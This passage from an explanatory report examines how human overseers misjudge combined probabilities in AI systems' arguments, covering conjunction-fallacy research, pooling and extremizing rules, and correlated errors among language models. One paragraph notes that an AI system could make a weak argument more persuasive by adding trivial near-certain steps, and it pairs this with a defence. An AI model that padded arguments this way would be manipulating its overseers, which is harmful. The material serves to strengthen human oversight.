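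The way a question is presented can greatly change how often people give a conjunction a higher estimate than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second estimate was higher for 65% of the students. That share fell to 25% when students were asked for the number of men out of 100, and to 11% when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55 before estimating the conjunction.

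Expertise did little to prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital physicians to rank the symptoms a patient might have by how likely they were. On average, 91% ranked the combination of a typical symptom and an unusual one as more likely than the unusual one alone. Misreading can't explain this result, since 60 of the 62 physicians asked said they hadn't taken a single symptom to mean that the patient had no others.

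Tversky and Kahneman also gave two versions of a question to 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. The other group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension at 0.47%. An AI's detailed account of how something will happen could similarly make the outcome seem more likely, even though each added detail is one more thing that has to be true.

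Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems to produce errors, so the rates don't show how often people make them in ordinary work. Counting fallacies can also miss serious mistakes. An overseer who gives the software update a probability of 79% has not committed the conjunction fallacy, but that estimate is 24 percentage points above the product, and the overseer will approve the update.

### Physicians and two-step outcomes

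Like overseers, physicians often have to combine the probabilities of several steps when they judge whether a treatment will succeed. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* (Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin, 2022) surveyed 215 physicians about outcomes that required two events. The research grew out of a case in which a child died of injuries from a prolonged labour, after advice that contained an error in combining probabilities.

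In one survey, 67 obstetricians considered a baby in a brow presentation, a position that usually has to change before a vaginal delivery is possible. They estimated the overall chance of a vaginal delivery, then the chance that the baby would turn, and then the chance of a vaginal delivery if it did. In another survey, 84 lung specialists estimated the chance that a biopsy would find cancer in a patient with a lump in the lung. For that to happen, the lump must be cancerous and the biopsy must detect the cancer.

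Of the 215 physicians, 168 (78.1%) gave the two-step outcome a probability at least as high as that of one of its steps. This measure is slightly looser than the conjunction fallacy because it includes ties, which are still wrong unless the other step is certain. Compared with the product of each physician's own probabilities for the two steps, the obstetricians overestimated the outcome by an average of 13 percentage points and the lung specialists by 20. Only one physician in the study gave exactly the product.

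Dependence between the two events does not justify an answer above the product, because the second estimate was already conditional on the first event. An obstetrician could coherently have gone above the product if they had another route to a vaginal delivery in mind. The biopsy question leaves less room for alternative routes, and its results were worse. Adding 13 to 20 points to the software update's 55% would bring it to between 68% and 75%, at or just below the threshold, and the update has four steps instead of two.

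A further 64 obstetricians estimated the two steps before the overall chance. Arkes and colleagues expected this order to help, but 70% still made the error, compared with 75% in the original order, a difference that was not statistically significant. A similar change had cut the error rate by more than half in the health survey. Perhaps estimating the number of men over 55 reminds people that one group is part of another, which is enough to avoid the fallacy but doesn't lead them to multiply. Arkes and colleagues concluded that the physicians either didn't know the multiplication rule or didn't recognise that it applied.

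### Jurors with the numbers in front of them

The physicians had to supply their own probabilities, whereas an overseer may get them from the AI. The closest experiments to that situation are in *Paradoxes and Probabilities* (Irvine, 2024), a doctoral dissertation on how jurors combine the parts of a legal claim.

In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than false. Most claims have several *elements*, and the plaintiff has to prove each to the same standard. If two independent elements are each 60% likely, both meet the standard, but the chance that both are true is 36%. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem.

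Irvine found only two earlier experiments with mock jurors that bear on how people combine the steps of an argument. In one, from 1978, Goldsmith asked Norwegian law students about a cigarette lighter found in a stolen car. The students judged how likely it was that the lighter belonged to the defendant, that the defendant had left it in the car, and that both were true. Their estimates that both were true were generally higher than the figures Goldsmith calculated from their other answers. Some students seemed to average the two separate probabilities, while others gave more weight to the higher or the lower one.

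#### Two elements or four

In Irvine's Study 1, 766 people recruited online acted as jurors. Bill had bought a house from Steve, who had described its plumbing as "excellent" when it was not. Bill had to prove up to four things:

- the false statement was about something that mattered to the sale;
- Steve knew that it was false;
- Bill reasonably believed it;
- Bill lost money because he relied on it.

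About half the participants judged a version with all four elements, and the others judged a version with two. Participants didn't lower their answers when Bill had more to prove. The average probability that he had proved his whole case was 66% with two elements and 68% with four. The participants were paying attention to the evidence, because they gave a strong version of the case 82% and a weak version 53%.

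Irvine also multiplied each person's ratings of the elements. The average product was 61% for two elements and 48% for four, so the overall answers were 5 and 20 percentage points above the products, respectively. These gaps could overstate the error, because the elements of a fraud claim may be linked. Irvine found only moderate correlations between the ratings of different elements across participants, but these correlations don't measure how strongly any one person believes the elements are linked.

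Study 2 varied the judge's instructions. One version told jurors to find for Bill if all four elements were more probably true than not. The other allowed them to find against him even then. The average probabilities were 58% and 56%, but 93 participants may have been too few to detect a small effect.

#### Twelve cases with stated probabilities

Study 3 removed most of the uncertainty about what the right answer was. Irvine gave 251 people 12 versions of a simplified case with two elements and stated a probability for each element. He explained independence with examples on a page of instructions and told participants to treat the elements as independent. They then gave a probability for the whole case.

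All the participants also saw a page that explained what a probability is and included a few practice questions. In one question, a boy named Ken can go out only if both his parents agree, and there is a 60% chance that his mother will agree and an 80% chance that his father will. Irvine showed this page to 130 people before the cases and to 121 people after them. The page did not state the multiplication rule, and people could move on regardless of their answers.

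The table shows results for seven of the 12 cases. The ceiling is the lower of the two stated probabilities.

| Stated probabilities | Product | Ceiling | Mean of the two | Average answer, practice before | Average answer, practice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 8% | 20% | 30% | 28.1% | 30.1% |
| 70% and 40% | 28% | 40% | 55% | 51.8% | 55.9% |
| 40% and 90% | 36% | 40% | 65% | 54.7% | 57.0% |
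| 60% and 60% | 36% | 60% | 60% | 57.5% | 58.6% |
| 70% and 70% | 49% | 70% | 70% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| 90% and 70% | 63% | 70% | 80% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| 90% and 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% | 86.6% | 87.5% |

In all nine cases with two different probabilities, including those not shown here, the average answer was above the ceiling. Some participants may not have believed that the elements were independent, but that can't explain averages above the ceiling.

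Averages can hide differences between people, so Irvine also looked for the rule that best described each person. The six candidates were the product, the mean, the first probability, the second, the higher and the lower. For each rule, Irvine averaged the distance between the person's answer and the rule's answer over all 12 cases. Irvine took the rule with the smallest average distance as that person's strategy, but classed the person as random if that distance was more than 10 percentage points.

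For example, if the elements have probabilities of 60% and 70% and a person answers 64%, the answer is 1 percentage point from the mean (65%), 4 from the lower probability, 6 from the higher one and 22 from the product (42%).

| Best-fitting rule | Practice before (130 people) | Practice after (121 people) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 71 | 68 | 139 |
| Product | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| Lower probability | 14 | 6 | 20 |
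| First probability | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Higher probability | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Second probability | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Random | 17 | 28 | 45 |

So 55% of participants averaged and 8% multiplied. Irvine's method distinguishes these two groups well, because the mean and the product differ by an average of 22 points over the 12 cases. It is less good at distinguishing the mean from the lower probability, which differ by only about 10 points, so some of the 139 may have leaned towards the lower number without the method detecting it.

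More people multiplied when the practice page came first (12%, 16 of 130) than when it came last (4%, 5 of 121), and the difference was statistically significant. Since the page didn't teach the rule, it probably reminded some people who already knew it. The share who averaged barely changed, at 55% and 56%.

#### Why the verdicts are weaker evidence

After giving a probability for each case, the participants said whether Bill should win or lose. In four of the 12 cases, both elements had probabilities above 50%, but the product of those probabilities was below 50%. In these four cases, 170 of the 251 participants (68%) found for Bill every time, and 23 (9%) never did.

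These verdicts may not be errors, because scholars disagree about what the law requires. Under some jury instructions, jurors must find for the plaintiff if each element is proved. Schwartz and Sober, who compared instructions across the United States, argue that most states also require the whole claim to be more likely than not. Allen and Pardo think jurors should compare the two sides' explanations and choose the more plausible one. A participant who multiplied correctly could therefore still have had a reason to find for Bill. The probability question was not ambiguous, because two independent elements at 60% each have a joint probability of 36% under any theory of law.

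In the case with probabilities of 70% and 40%, Bill should lose even if jurors check the elements one by one, since one of them is more likely false than true. But about two thirds of the participants found for him. Their verdicts generally followed the probabilities they had just stated, agreeing with them in an average of 11.2 cases out of 12. A wrong probability is therefore likely to lead to a wrong decision. An overseer whose rule is to approve only above 75% has even less reason to depart from the number.

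#### Words instead of numbers

In Study 4, Irvine replaced the stated probabilities with phrases ranging from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The study had 399 participants in three groups. Before judging the whole case, one group turned each phrase into a number, another said whether each element was proved, and the third did neither. Everyone saw the practice page first.

Of the 124 people who turned the phrases into numbers, 75 averaged the numbers, 16 followed the lower one, and only 6 (5%) multiplied them. In Study 3, 12% of those who had the practice page first multiplied the numbers, but Irvine had not assigned people to the two studies at random.

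All three groups also translated the phrases into numbers at the end, so Irvine could compare them on the same measure. On that measure, 42% of those who had written down numbers during the task were classified as random, compared with 57% of those who had answered no questions about the elements and 72% of those who had given yes-or-no answers. Writing down a number for each step seems to make people's reasoning more consistent, but it doesn't lead many of them to multiply the numbers.

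None of Irvine's participants was checking an AI's work, and a professional overseer may know more about probability than people recruited online. But very few participants used the right rule, even though they were given the numbers, told that the elements were independent, and told what that meant.

### Why people get the whole wrong

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for these errors. The explanations lead to different predictions for longer arguments, and some apply only when people estimate the probabilities themselves.

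#### Resemblance

Tversky and Kahneman argued that people often judge probability by *representativeness*, or how well a description fits their picture of someone or something. Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller" does. If this explanation is right, adding steps to an argument can make it seem more probable if each step makes the story better.

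Resemblance can't fully explain the conjunction fallacy. In *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, Costello and Watts (2016) cite experiments by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen that included questions about aliens on imaginary planets. Participants had no picture of a typical alien, but committed the fallacy as often as in problems like Linda's. They also committed it as often when the conjunction combined a fact about Linda with a fact about an unrelated man.

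Tversky and Kahneman had found that connections between the parts do matter. In one of their problems, 58% of students thought it more probable that a man was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, the rate was 29%. Resemblance and causal stories may therefore add to an error that has another source, but they don't apply to two bare numbers such as 60% and 60%.

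#### Averaging and anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people might average the probabilities of the parts when they have them as numbers. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, proposed a reason. In their theory, people estimate the probability of a one-off event with an intuitive system that works without numbers and can carry out only simple operations, such as splitting the difference between two parts. A slower, deliberate system then turns the result into a number. In two experiments, people often did split the difference, and they made the same kind of error when they answered in words.

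Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues developed a more flexible version, in which people give more weight to the less probable part:

estimate = β × (lower probability) + (1 − β) × (higher probability),

where β is between 0.5 and 1. With a β of 0.7, subclaims at 80% and 90% give 83%, while the product is 72%. Random error then moves each answer up or down.

This averaging model fits felt probabilities poorly. Its average answer is higher than the probability of the less likely part unless the two parts are equally likely, so it predicts that at least half of all answers will be conjunction fallacies. But Costello and Watts cite an experiment in which the rate was as low as 10% when both parts were improbable. An average also can't be higher than both parts, yet 48% of students in one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems ranked a conjunction above both, as did about 12% of the physicians surveyed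 by Arkes and colleagues. Random error could produce some of these answers, but 48% seems too high for error alone to explain.

A related explanation is *anchoring*, in which a person starts from one of the probabilities and adjusts it too little for the others. Irvine cites a study in which people who thought aloud seemed to start from one number and subtract from it, and another that suggests people start from the lowest number. For the software update, an overseer might start at 80%, take off a few points for the other three risks and end at 75%.

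Averaging and anchoring lead to different answers for long arguments. If an argument has ten steps at 90% each, a person who averages says 90%, while a person who anchors on 90% and subtracts something for each step gives a lower number, though probably not as low as the roughly 35% that comes from multiplying the steps.

#### Noise and small samples

Costello and Watts proposed that people follow probability theory but make random mistakes when they consult their memories. In their model, a person judges the probability of an event by counting how many remembered episodes include it. Each episode has a small chance d of being misread, so that an episode with the event counts as one without it, or the reverse. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is

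(1 − 2d) × P + d.

If d is 10%, the average estimate is 82% for a true probability of 90%, 54% for 55%, and 18% for 10%. The errors are random, but they move the average estimate towards 50%.

In this model people estimate a conjunction by counting the episodes that include both events, not by calculating it from its parts, and this count has its own errors. Suppose the true figures are 30% for one part and 28% for the conjunction. Because the two estimates vary from one occasion to the next, the conjunction will come out higher almost half the time. In the simplest version of the model, the rate of conjunction fallacies can approach 50% but not exceed it. That fits the replications with clearer wording but not the original 85% for Linda, and Costello and Watts later extended the model to allow higher rates. Tversky and Kahneman had already rejected the general idea that people have coherent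 beliefs disturbed by error.

The best evidence for the noise model comes from a sum that should be zero:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

The pull towards 50% cancels out in this sum, so the model predicts that the sum will average zero even when each estimate is biased. Costello and Watts found averages very close to zero. But the weighted-average model makes the same prediction if people give the lower of P(A) and P(B) a weight of β for "and" and 1 − β for "or", because the two estimates then add up to P(A) + P(B). The result therefore doesn't distinguish between these two models, though it is evidence against some other theories of probability judgement.

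*Sampling models* produce a similar pull through a different mechanism. The formula given earlier for the Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler, with N cases and a pull of strength α, gives the same average estimate as the noise model with d = α / (N + 2α).

The pull is stronger for a conjunction if people consider fewer cases for it because it is harder to imagine. For example, suppose α is 1, one part has a true probability of 20%, and the conjunction has a true probability of 15%. A person who considers eight cases for the part and three for the conjunction will, on average, estimate 26% for the part and 29% for the conjunction. Rating the conjunction as more probable than one of its parts is a conjunction fallacy, and here it arises without the person averaging the probabilities of the parts.

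#### Supplied numbers and longer arguments

Irvine's results let us compare these explanations when people are given the numbers. Noise and small samples can pull an estimate towards 50%, but not past it. With two independent elements at 60%, they could raise the average answer from the correct 36% to 50% at most, but it was about 58%. With two elements at 90%, they should have lowered the average answer below the correct 81%, but it was about 87%. Averaging fits both results much better.

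Costello and Watts could fairly reply that their model describes estimates from memory, and that a person with two numbers on a page doesn't need to recall anything. Each explanation may be right for a different kind of task. Someone who judges from experience whether an update is safe may be making roughly coherent but noisy estimates. When an AI gives the same person four probabilities, the more likely mistake is to average them.

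Noise and sampling models predict that as an argument gets longer and its true probability falls, people's answers will fall too. With a d of 10%, ten independent steps at 90% should get an average answer of 38%, close to the correct 35%. If people average the steps instead, the number of steps makes no difference. The results of Irvine's Study 1 are closer to averaging, since answers did not fall when the number of elements rose from two to four. But those participants had to judge the elements' probabilities for themselves, and may have thought that some elements followed almost automatically from others. Irvine never gave anyone more than two stated probabilities to combine, so the prediction for long arguments with supplied numbers remains untested.

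Averaging can also make a conclusion look more probable when a nearly certain step is added. Suppose the AI adds a fifth subclaim to the software argument, that the update installs correctly, and gives it 99%. The mean rises from 86% to 89%, while the product falls slightly, from 55.1% to 54.5%. Irvine suggests a similar experiment, in which some elements of a legal claim are certain, to see whether they raise the overall answer. If they do, an AI system could make a weak argument more persuasive by adding trivial steps. An overseer can guard against this by finding the least probable step that the conclusion requires, because the conclusion cannot be more probable than that step. In the software argument, that step is still compatibility, at 80%.

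## Pooling several estimates of the same claim

Suppose the overseer asks three AI systems how likely the software update is to be compatible with the programs that depend on it. Each system would have said 50% before examining the code, and says 70% after examining it.

Odds of 70% are 7 to 3, so each system has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7/3. If the three found separate evidence, the overseer should count all of it:

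1 × 7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 12.7,

which is a probability of 93%. If all three read the same test log and reasoned about it in the same way, the second and third systems add nothing, and the answer stays at 70%. With the other three subclaims as before, the simple product for the whole update is 64% in the first case and 48% in the second.

The systems' evidence is separate, or independent, if learning what one system found would not help us predict what another found once we already knew whether the update is compatible. An overseer can't check this by looking at three estimates of 70%, because systems with shared evidence and systems with independent evidence can both produce them. Differing estimates wouldn't settle it either, since 65%, 70% and 75% could come from three systems that read the same log and made different small errors.

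### Three pooling rules

*Linear pooling* is a weighted average of the probabilities:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, estimates of 70%, 80% and 90% pool to 80%. *Logarithmic pooling* multiplies the odds instead, each raised to the power of its weight:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging their logarithms. For estimates of 70%, 80% and 90%, the odds are 7/3, 4 and 9, their geometric mean is 4.38, and the pooled probability is 81%.

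Linear pooling is correct if the overseer believes that one of the systems has the correct probability but doesn't know which. Each system's weight is then the overseer's probability that it is the correct one. Logarithmic pooling suits systems that saw the same evidence and made random errors in weighing it. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, and one system overstates the odds by a factor of four while another understates them by the same factor. They report 98.7% and 82.6%. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 90.7% and logarithmic pooling gives 95%.

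Logarithmic pooling also fits better with updating on new evidence. If everyone agrees on the evidence's likelihood ratio, it gives the same answer whether the systems update before the pooling or the overseer updates after it. With linear pooling, the order matters. For the server error described earlier, which had a likelihood ratio of one sixth, linear pooling turns the estimates of 70%, 80% and 90% into 43% if each system updates first and 40% if the overseer pools first.

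If each system's probabilities are coherent, linear pooling with fixed weights keeps them coherent, but logarithmic pooling may not if the overseer applies it to one claim at a time. Suppose exactly one of three bugs caused a crash. One system gives the bugs probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. With equal weights, linear pooling yields 45%, 45% and 10%. Logarithmic pooling of each bug separately yields 40%, 40% and 10%, which add up to only 90%, so the overseer has to rescale them.

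Averaging can also mislead when an argument has several steps. Suppose one system gives two independent subclaims 90% each, and another gives them 50% each. Averaging first and then multiplying gives a 70% × 70% = 49% probability that both are true. Multiplying first gives 81% and 25%, which average 53%. If one of the systems is right and the overseer doesn't know which, 53% is the correct figure, so the overseer should average the systems' probabilities for the conclusion rather than for each step.

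### Going beyond the average

Neither rule can give an answer higher than the highest estimate, so neither can turn three 70%s into 93%. *Extremizing* can. It raises the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a.

If three systems each estimate 70%, a power of *a* = 1 leaves the pooled estimate at 70%, *a* = 2 gives 84%, and *a* = 3 gives 93%, which is right if their evidence is independent. To choose *a*, the overseer therefore has to judge how much the systems' evidence overlaps.

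This version of the formula assumes a prior of 50%. In general, what the overseer should amplify is the distance from the prior:

extremized odds = prior odds × (pooled odds / prior odds)^a.

If 90% of all updates are compatible, a system that examines one update and says 70% has found evidence against compatibility. If three systems each say 70% based on independent evidence, the combined probability is 14%, but an overseer who pushed 70% towards the nearest extreme would say 93%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, a paper on pooling forecasts, describes extremizing as a move towards the nearest extreme or, more precisely, away from the prior.

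*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) argues that averaged forecasts are too close to 50% partly because the probability scale has ends. A forecaster whose correct answer is 95% has far more room to err downwards than upwards, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. This affects the plain average but not the median, and arguably not the average of the log-odds. The other usual reason for extremizing, or moving the combined forecast away from 50%, is that forecasters hold different information. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best way to combine them, because it doesn't behave as if it collected what each forecaster knows.

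Forecasting data support extremizing the pooled estimates of groups of people. Satopää and colleagues (2014) fitted a model that extremizes the average log-odds, and Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that extremizing improved averaged forecasts of international events. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) compared many pooling methods by their effects on bias, information and noise. A method that only cancels noise can leave most of the forecasters' separate knowledge unused.

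The quiz data from Stinson and colleagues, described earlier, allow a direct comparison of the rules. A single randomly chosen rating was on the right side of 50% for 62% of claims. A majority vote of ten or more people approached 70%, an average of 100 ratings reached about 75%, and an average of log-odds reached about 77% with 50 or more ratings. Adding the log-odds, which is correct for independent evidence, picks the same side as averaging them and so is right equally often. But the sum was far too confident, and the averages were not confident enough. Because the participants' knowledge overlapped only partly, the right multiplier for the average log-odds lay between 1 and the number of people.

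It is hard to know in advance exactly where it lies. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on a forum for effective altruism, acknowledges that extremizing has performed well on geopolitical questions but expresses caution about the power, an extra number that the user has to choose. A power that suited one set of questions and forecasters may be wrong for the next. Sometimes the power should be below 1, which *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls anti-extremizing. For example, if three copies of one system all say 70%, and that system overstates its evidence by a factor of two, the right answer is about 60%.

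### What people do with several forecasts

People usually average numeric forecasts but not verbal ones. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022) report eight studies with 7,334 participants in *Combining Probability Forecasts*. When two advisers each said 60%, people tended to answer about 60%. When both said "likely", many concluded that the event was "very likely", as if each forecast were separate evidence.

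In one of the studies, described in Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*, two fictional financial advisers said that a share price was "rather likely" to rise, which stood for 7 on a ten-point scale. More than 29% of participants who saw these words answered 8 or higher, compared with just over 10% of those who saw numbers. Most people in both groups therefore did not go beyond the advisers' estimate. The pattern held for bets on a football game and for forecasts that arrived one after another. According to *How to Combine Experts' Predictions?*, a summary by the American science advocacy group ACSH, it also grew with the number of advisers, up to about five. Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several explanations and found no strong support for any of them.

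One explanation is that some phrases, such as "there is a chance", draw attention to the event happening, while others, such as "it is not completely certain", draw attention to it not happening. In *Combining verbal forecasts*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) showed 597 people a forecast about a share price and then an identical one from a second analyst. The table gives the average change in their ratings, on a ten-point scale, after the second forecast.

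| Both analysts' forecast | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| "Rather likely" | +1.01 |
| "A chance" | +0.86 |
| "30–40% likely" | +0.55 |
| "60–70% likely" | +0.50 |
| "Not completely certain" | −0.52 |
| "Rather unlikely" | −0.66 |

Participants took "a chance" to mean about 42% and "not completely certain" to mean about 52%, yet repeating "a chance" raised their ratings and repeating "not completely certain" lowered them. Repeating numerical forecasts had a similar but milder effect, which wasn't always sensible. Two forecasts of 30–40% made a rise seem more likely than one did, although from a prior of 50% two should make it seem less likely.

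In another of their studies, with 920 people, the two forecasts used different phrases. "Rather unlikely" and "not quite certain" averaged 40% when people judged them separately, but 33% when they judged them as two opinions on the same shares. The average for "a chance" and "rather likely" rose from 50% to 54%. An AI system's choice between two phrases with similar meanings can therefore affect whether a second opinion raises or lowers the overseer's estimate.

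None of this depends on whether the advisers' evidence is independent, although it should. Earlier research had mostly found that people are insensitive to independence. *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* (Strueder and Windschitl, 2024) made the difference hard to miss. Participants estimated a tennis doubles team's chances of winning from two scouts' forecasts. In some matches each scout had watched a different player, and in others both scouts had watched both players. The players had been paired at random, so one player's skill was unrelated to the other's.

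People moved their estimates more when the two scouts used separate evidence. In the first study, which had 241 participants, both scouts gave identical forecasts. The second scout's forecast moved estimates away from the middle of a nine-point scale by an average of 0.38 points when the evidence was separate and 0.22 when it was the same. In the second study, where the two forecasts differed slightly, the averages were 0.36 and 0.22. Forecasts in words again moved people more than forecasts in numbers, by 0.45 points compared with 0.15 in the first study. Strueder and Windschitl had expected people to be more sensitive to independence when the forecasts were in words, but the format made no clear difference.

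The response was small, however. Two independent forecasts of 70% from a 50% prior justify an estimate of 84%, a move of more than one point if the scale is evenly spaced. In the first study, participants left their estimate unchanged in 57% of matches. In the second, people moved towards whichever forecast came last, so the order of the forecasts mattered far more than the scouts' independence. An overseer who knows which files each AI system read will probably adjust in the right direction but by too little.

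### Counting the same evidence twice

The opposite mistake is *correlation neglect*, which means treating sources that share information or errors as if they were independent. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) isolated it with a task that took only simple arithmetic to answer correctly. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an equally reliable estimate. Participants saw A's estimate directly and received three reports from intermediaries. In the control group, the reports passed on the estimates of B, C and D. In the other group, each report was the average of A's estimate and one of the others, and the participants knew this.

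In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, with a mean of 7.75. People in the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Since they knew how the intermediaries worked, they could recover the originals (for example, 2 × 10.5 − 12 = 9). Anyone who averaged the four visible numbers got 9.88, which was too high because A's estimate of 12 was in all of them. In Enke and Zimmermann's 2013 working paper, the second group's median answer in this round was 9.2, compared with 7.95 in the control group.

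To compare rounds, Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer from 0, for someone who removed the overlap completely, to 1, for someone who ignored it. In the published experiment, the median was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 without, according to the online appendix. Tripling the stakes barely changed the median for overlapping reports (0.65), and people didn't improve over ten rounds. In a statistical model with two groups, 17% of people were close to the correct method, with a score of 0.06, and the other 83% averaged 0.79. The error persisted in experimental markets where everyone received overlapping reports. Prices were too high when A's estimate was high and too low when it was low.

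Most participants could do the arithmetic. In a simpler version of the task, the median score was zero, and prompting people to attend to the overlap and the original estimates had large effects. Their difficulty was in noticing the problem when they had several numbers to deal with.

For an overseer, the equivalent of computer A might be a test log that several AI systems have read, or a widely copied web page. But the overseer has a harder task than these participants, who knew exactly how much of each report came from A. The overseer would have to measure the shared part of three AI estimates before subtracting it.

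### The effective number of sources

Suppose n sources each make an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

(nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) / n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent sources would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective number* of independent sources:

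m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

When r is 0, m equals n, and when r is 1, m is 1 however many sources there are. For values in between, m rises towards 1/r as n grows, so with a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand sources count for less than two independent ones.

This number is also the right power for extremizing if each source is calibrated and the errors in log-odds follow a bell curve with the same correlation between every pair. Each cell in the table gives the effective number, with the pooled probability in brackets, for systems that all estimate 70% from a prior of 50%.

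| Correlation of errors | 3 systems | 9 systems | Unlimited systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 (93%) | 9 (99.95%) | no ceiling |
| 0.1 | 2.5 (89%) | 5 (98.6%) | 10 (99.98%) |
| 0.39 | 1.7 (81%) | 2.2 (86%) | 2.6 (90%) |
| 1 | 1 (70%) | 1 (70%) | 1 (70%) |

Tests of real AI models found a correlation of 0.39. With that correlation, no number of systems could justify the probability of 93% that three independent systems justify.

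### How much AI systems share their errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% among 349 models on another, where it would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models with different makers and designs. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. An overseer who picks the three most accurate systems may therefore get three that tend to make the same errors.

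Older models showed the pattern too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On one of these questions, all 37 gave the same wrong answer out of nine.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel with such overlap is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the errors had been independent.

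Kohli tested the obvious remedies and found that rewording the prompt and adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference, while asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Using only the best model from each developer reduced the effective number to 1.9. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, but on two similar tasks the best member beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Statistical methods that estimate each judge's reliability had worked well on the human ratings collected by Stinson and colleagues, but here they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

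Part of this correlation may come from the task. When a sentence is ambiguous, a shared "error" may be a reasonable reading that differs from the majority view of 100 people. The figure of 0.39 also may not carry over to estimates about software, because Kohli's models date from 2025 or earlier and gave labels instead of probabilities.

Newer results are similar. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same kinds of task with 32 models and got between 2.0 and 2.2 effective votes, about as many as Kohli got from nine. When the aim was instead to reproduce how human opinion divides on each item, the 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of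 questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Replacing a strong model that repeats another's mistakes with a weaker one that makes different mistakes can make a panel somewhat more accurate. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members of each. The models they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. The swaps raised a measure of the diversity of the panel's errors by 25% to 56%, and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

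Repeated runs of a single system share its training and usually its evidence, so the overseer should expect to gain even less from pooling them. Averaging their log-odds removes random variation between runs, as it would for GLM 5.3 in Potash's tests, but leaves every error the runs share. If ten runs all give 70%, their agreement is therefore not a reason to go higher.

### Choosing a figure

An overseer can often avoid guessing the correlation by asking each system what its estimate is based on. If all three cite the same test log, the overseer should count the log once. If one ran the tests, another read the code and the third checked records of past failures, a combined estimate well above 70% is reasonable, though their shared training could still make them misread separate evidence in the same way. The overseer should also check whether an AI's evidence overlaps with their own.

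A record of past cases is even better. Suppose the three systems all gave probabilities of about 70% to 60 earlier claims of this kind, and 51 of them turned out to be true. The overseer can then use 85%, with a margin of error of about nine points, without knowing how the systems' errors are related. Stinson and colleagues corrected their pooled estimates on the same principle. Using only 50 to 100 claims whose truth was known, they removed most of the summed log-odds' overconfidence and the averages' underconfidence on hundreds of new claims.

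Without a record, the overseer can work out the decision at both ends of the range. If the three systems are calibrated, compatibility is between 70% and 93%, and the simple product for the whole update is between 48% and 64%. Both 48% and 64% are below the 75% threshold, so the overseer should reject the update whether or not the systems are independent.

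## Weighing an AI's estimate against one's own evidence

An overseer who reads some of the code or runs a test has their own evidence to combine with the AI's estimate. The arithmetic is the same as for pooling estimates from two AI systems, but the overseer may give their own estimate too much or too little weight.

### The correct update

Suppose tests have confirmed the other three subclaims about the software update, so it is safe if and only if it is compatible with the programs that depend on it. The overseer will still approve it only if the probability of compatibility is above 75%. The overseer and the AI both have a prior of 50%. After reading part of the code, the overseer estimates the probability at 60%, and the AI estimates it at 80%.

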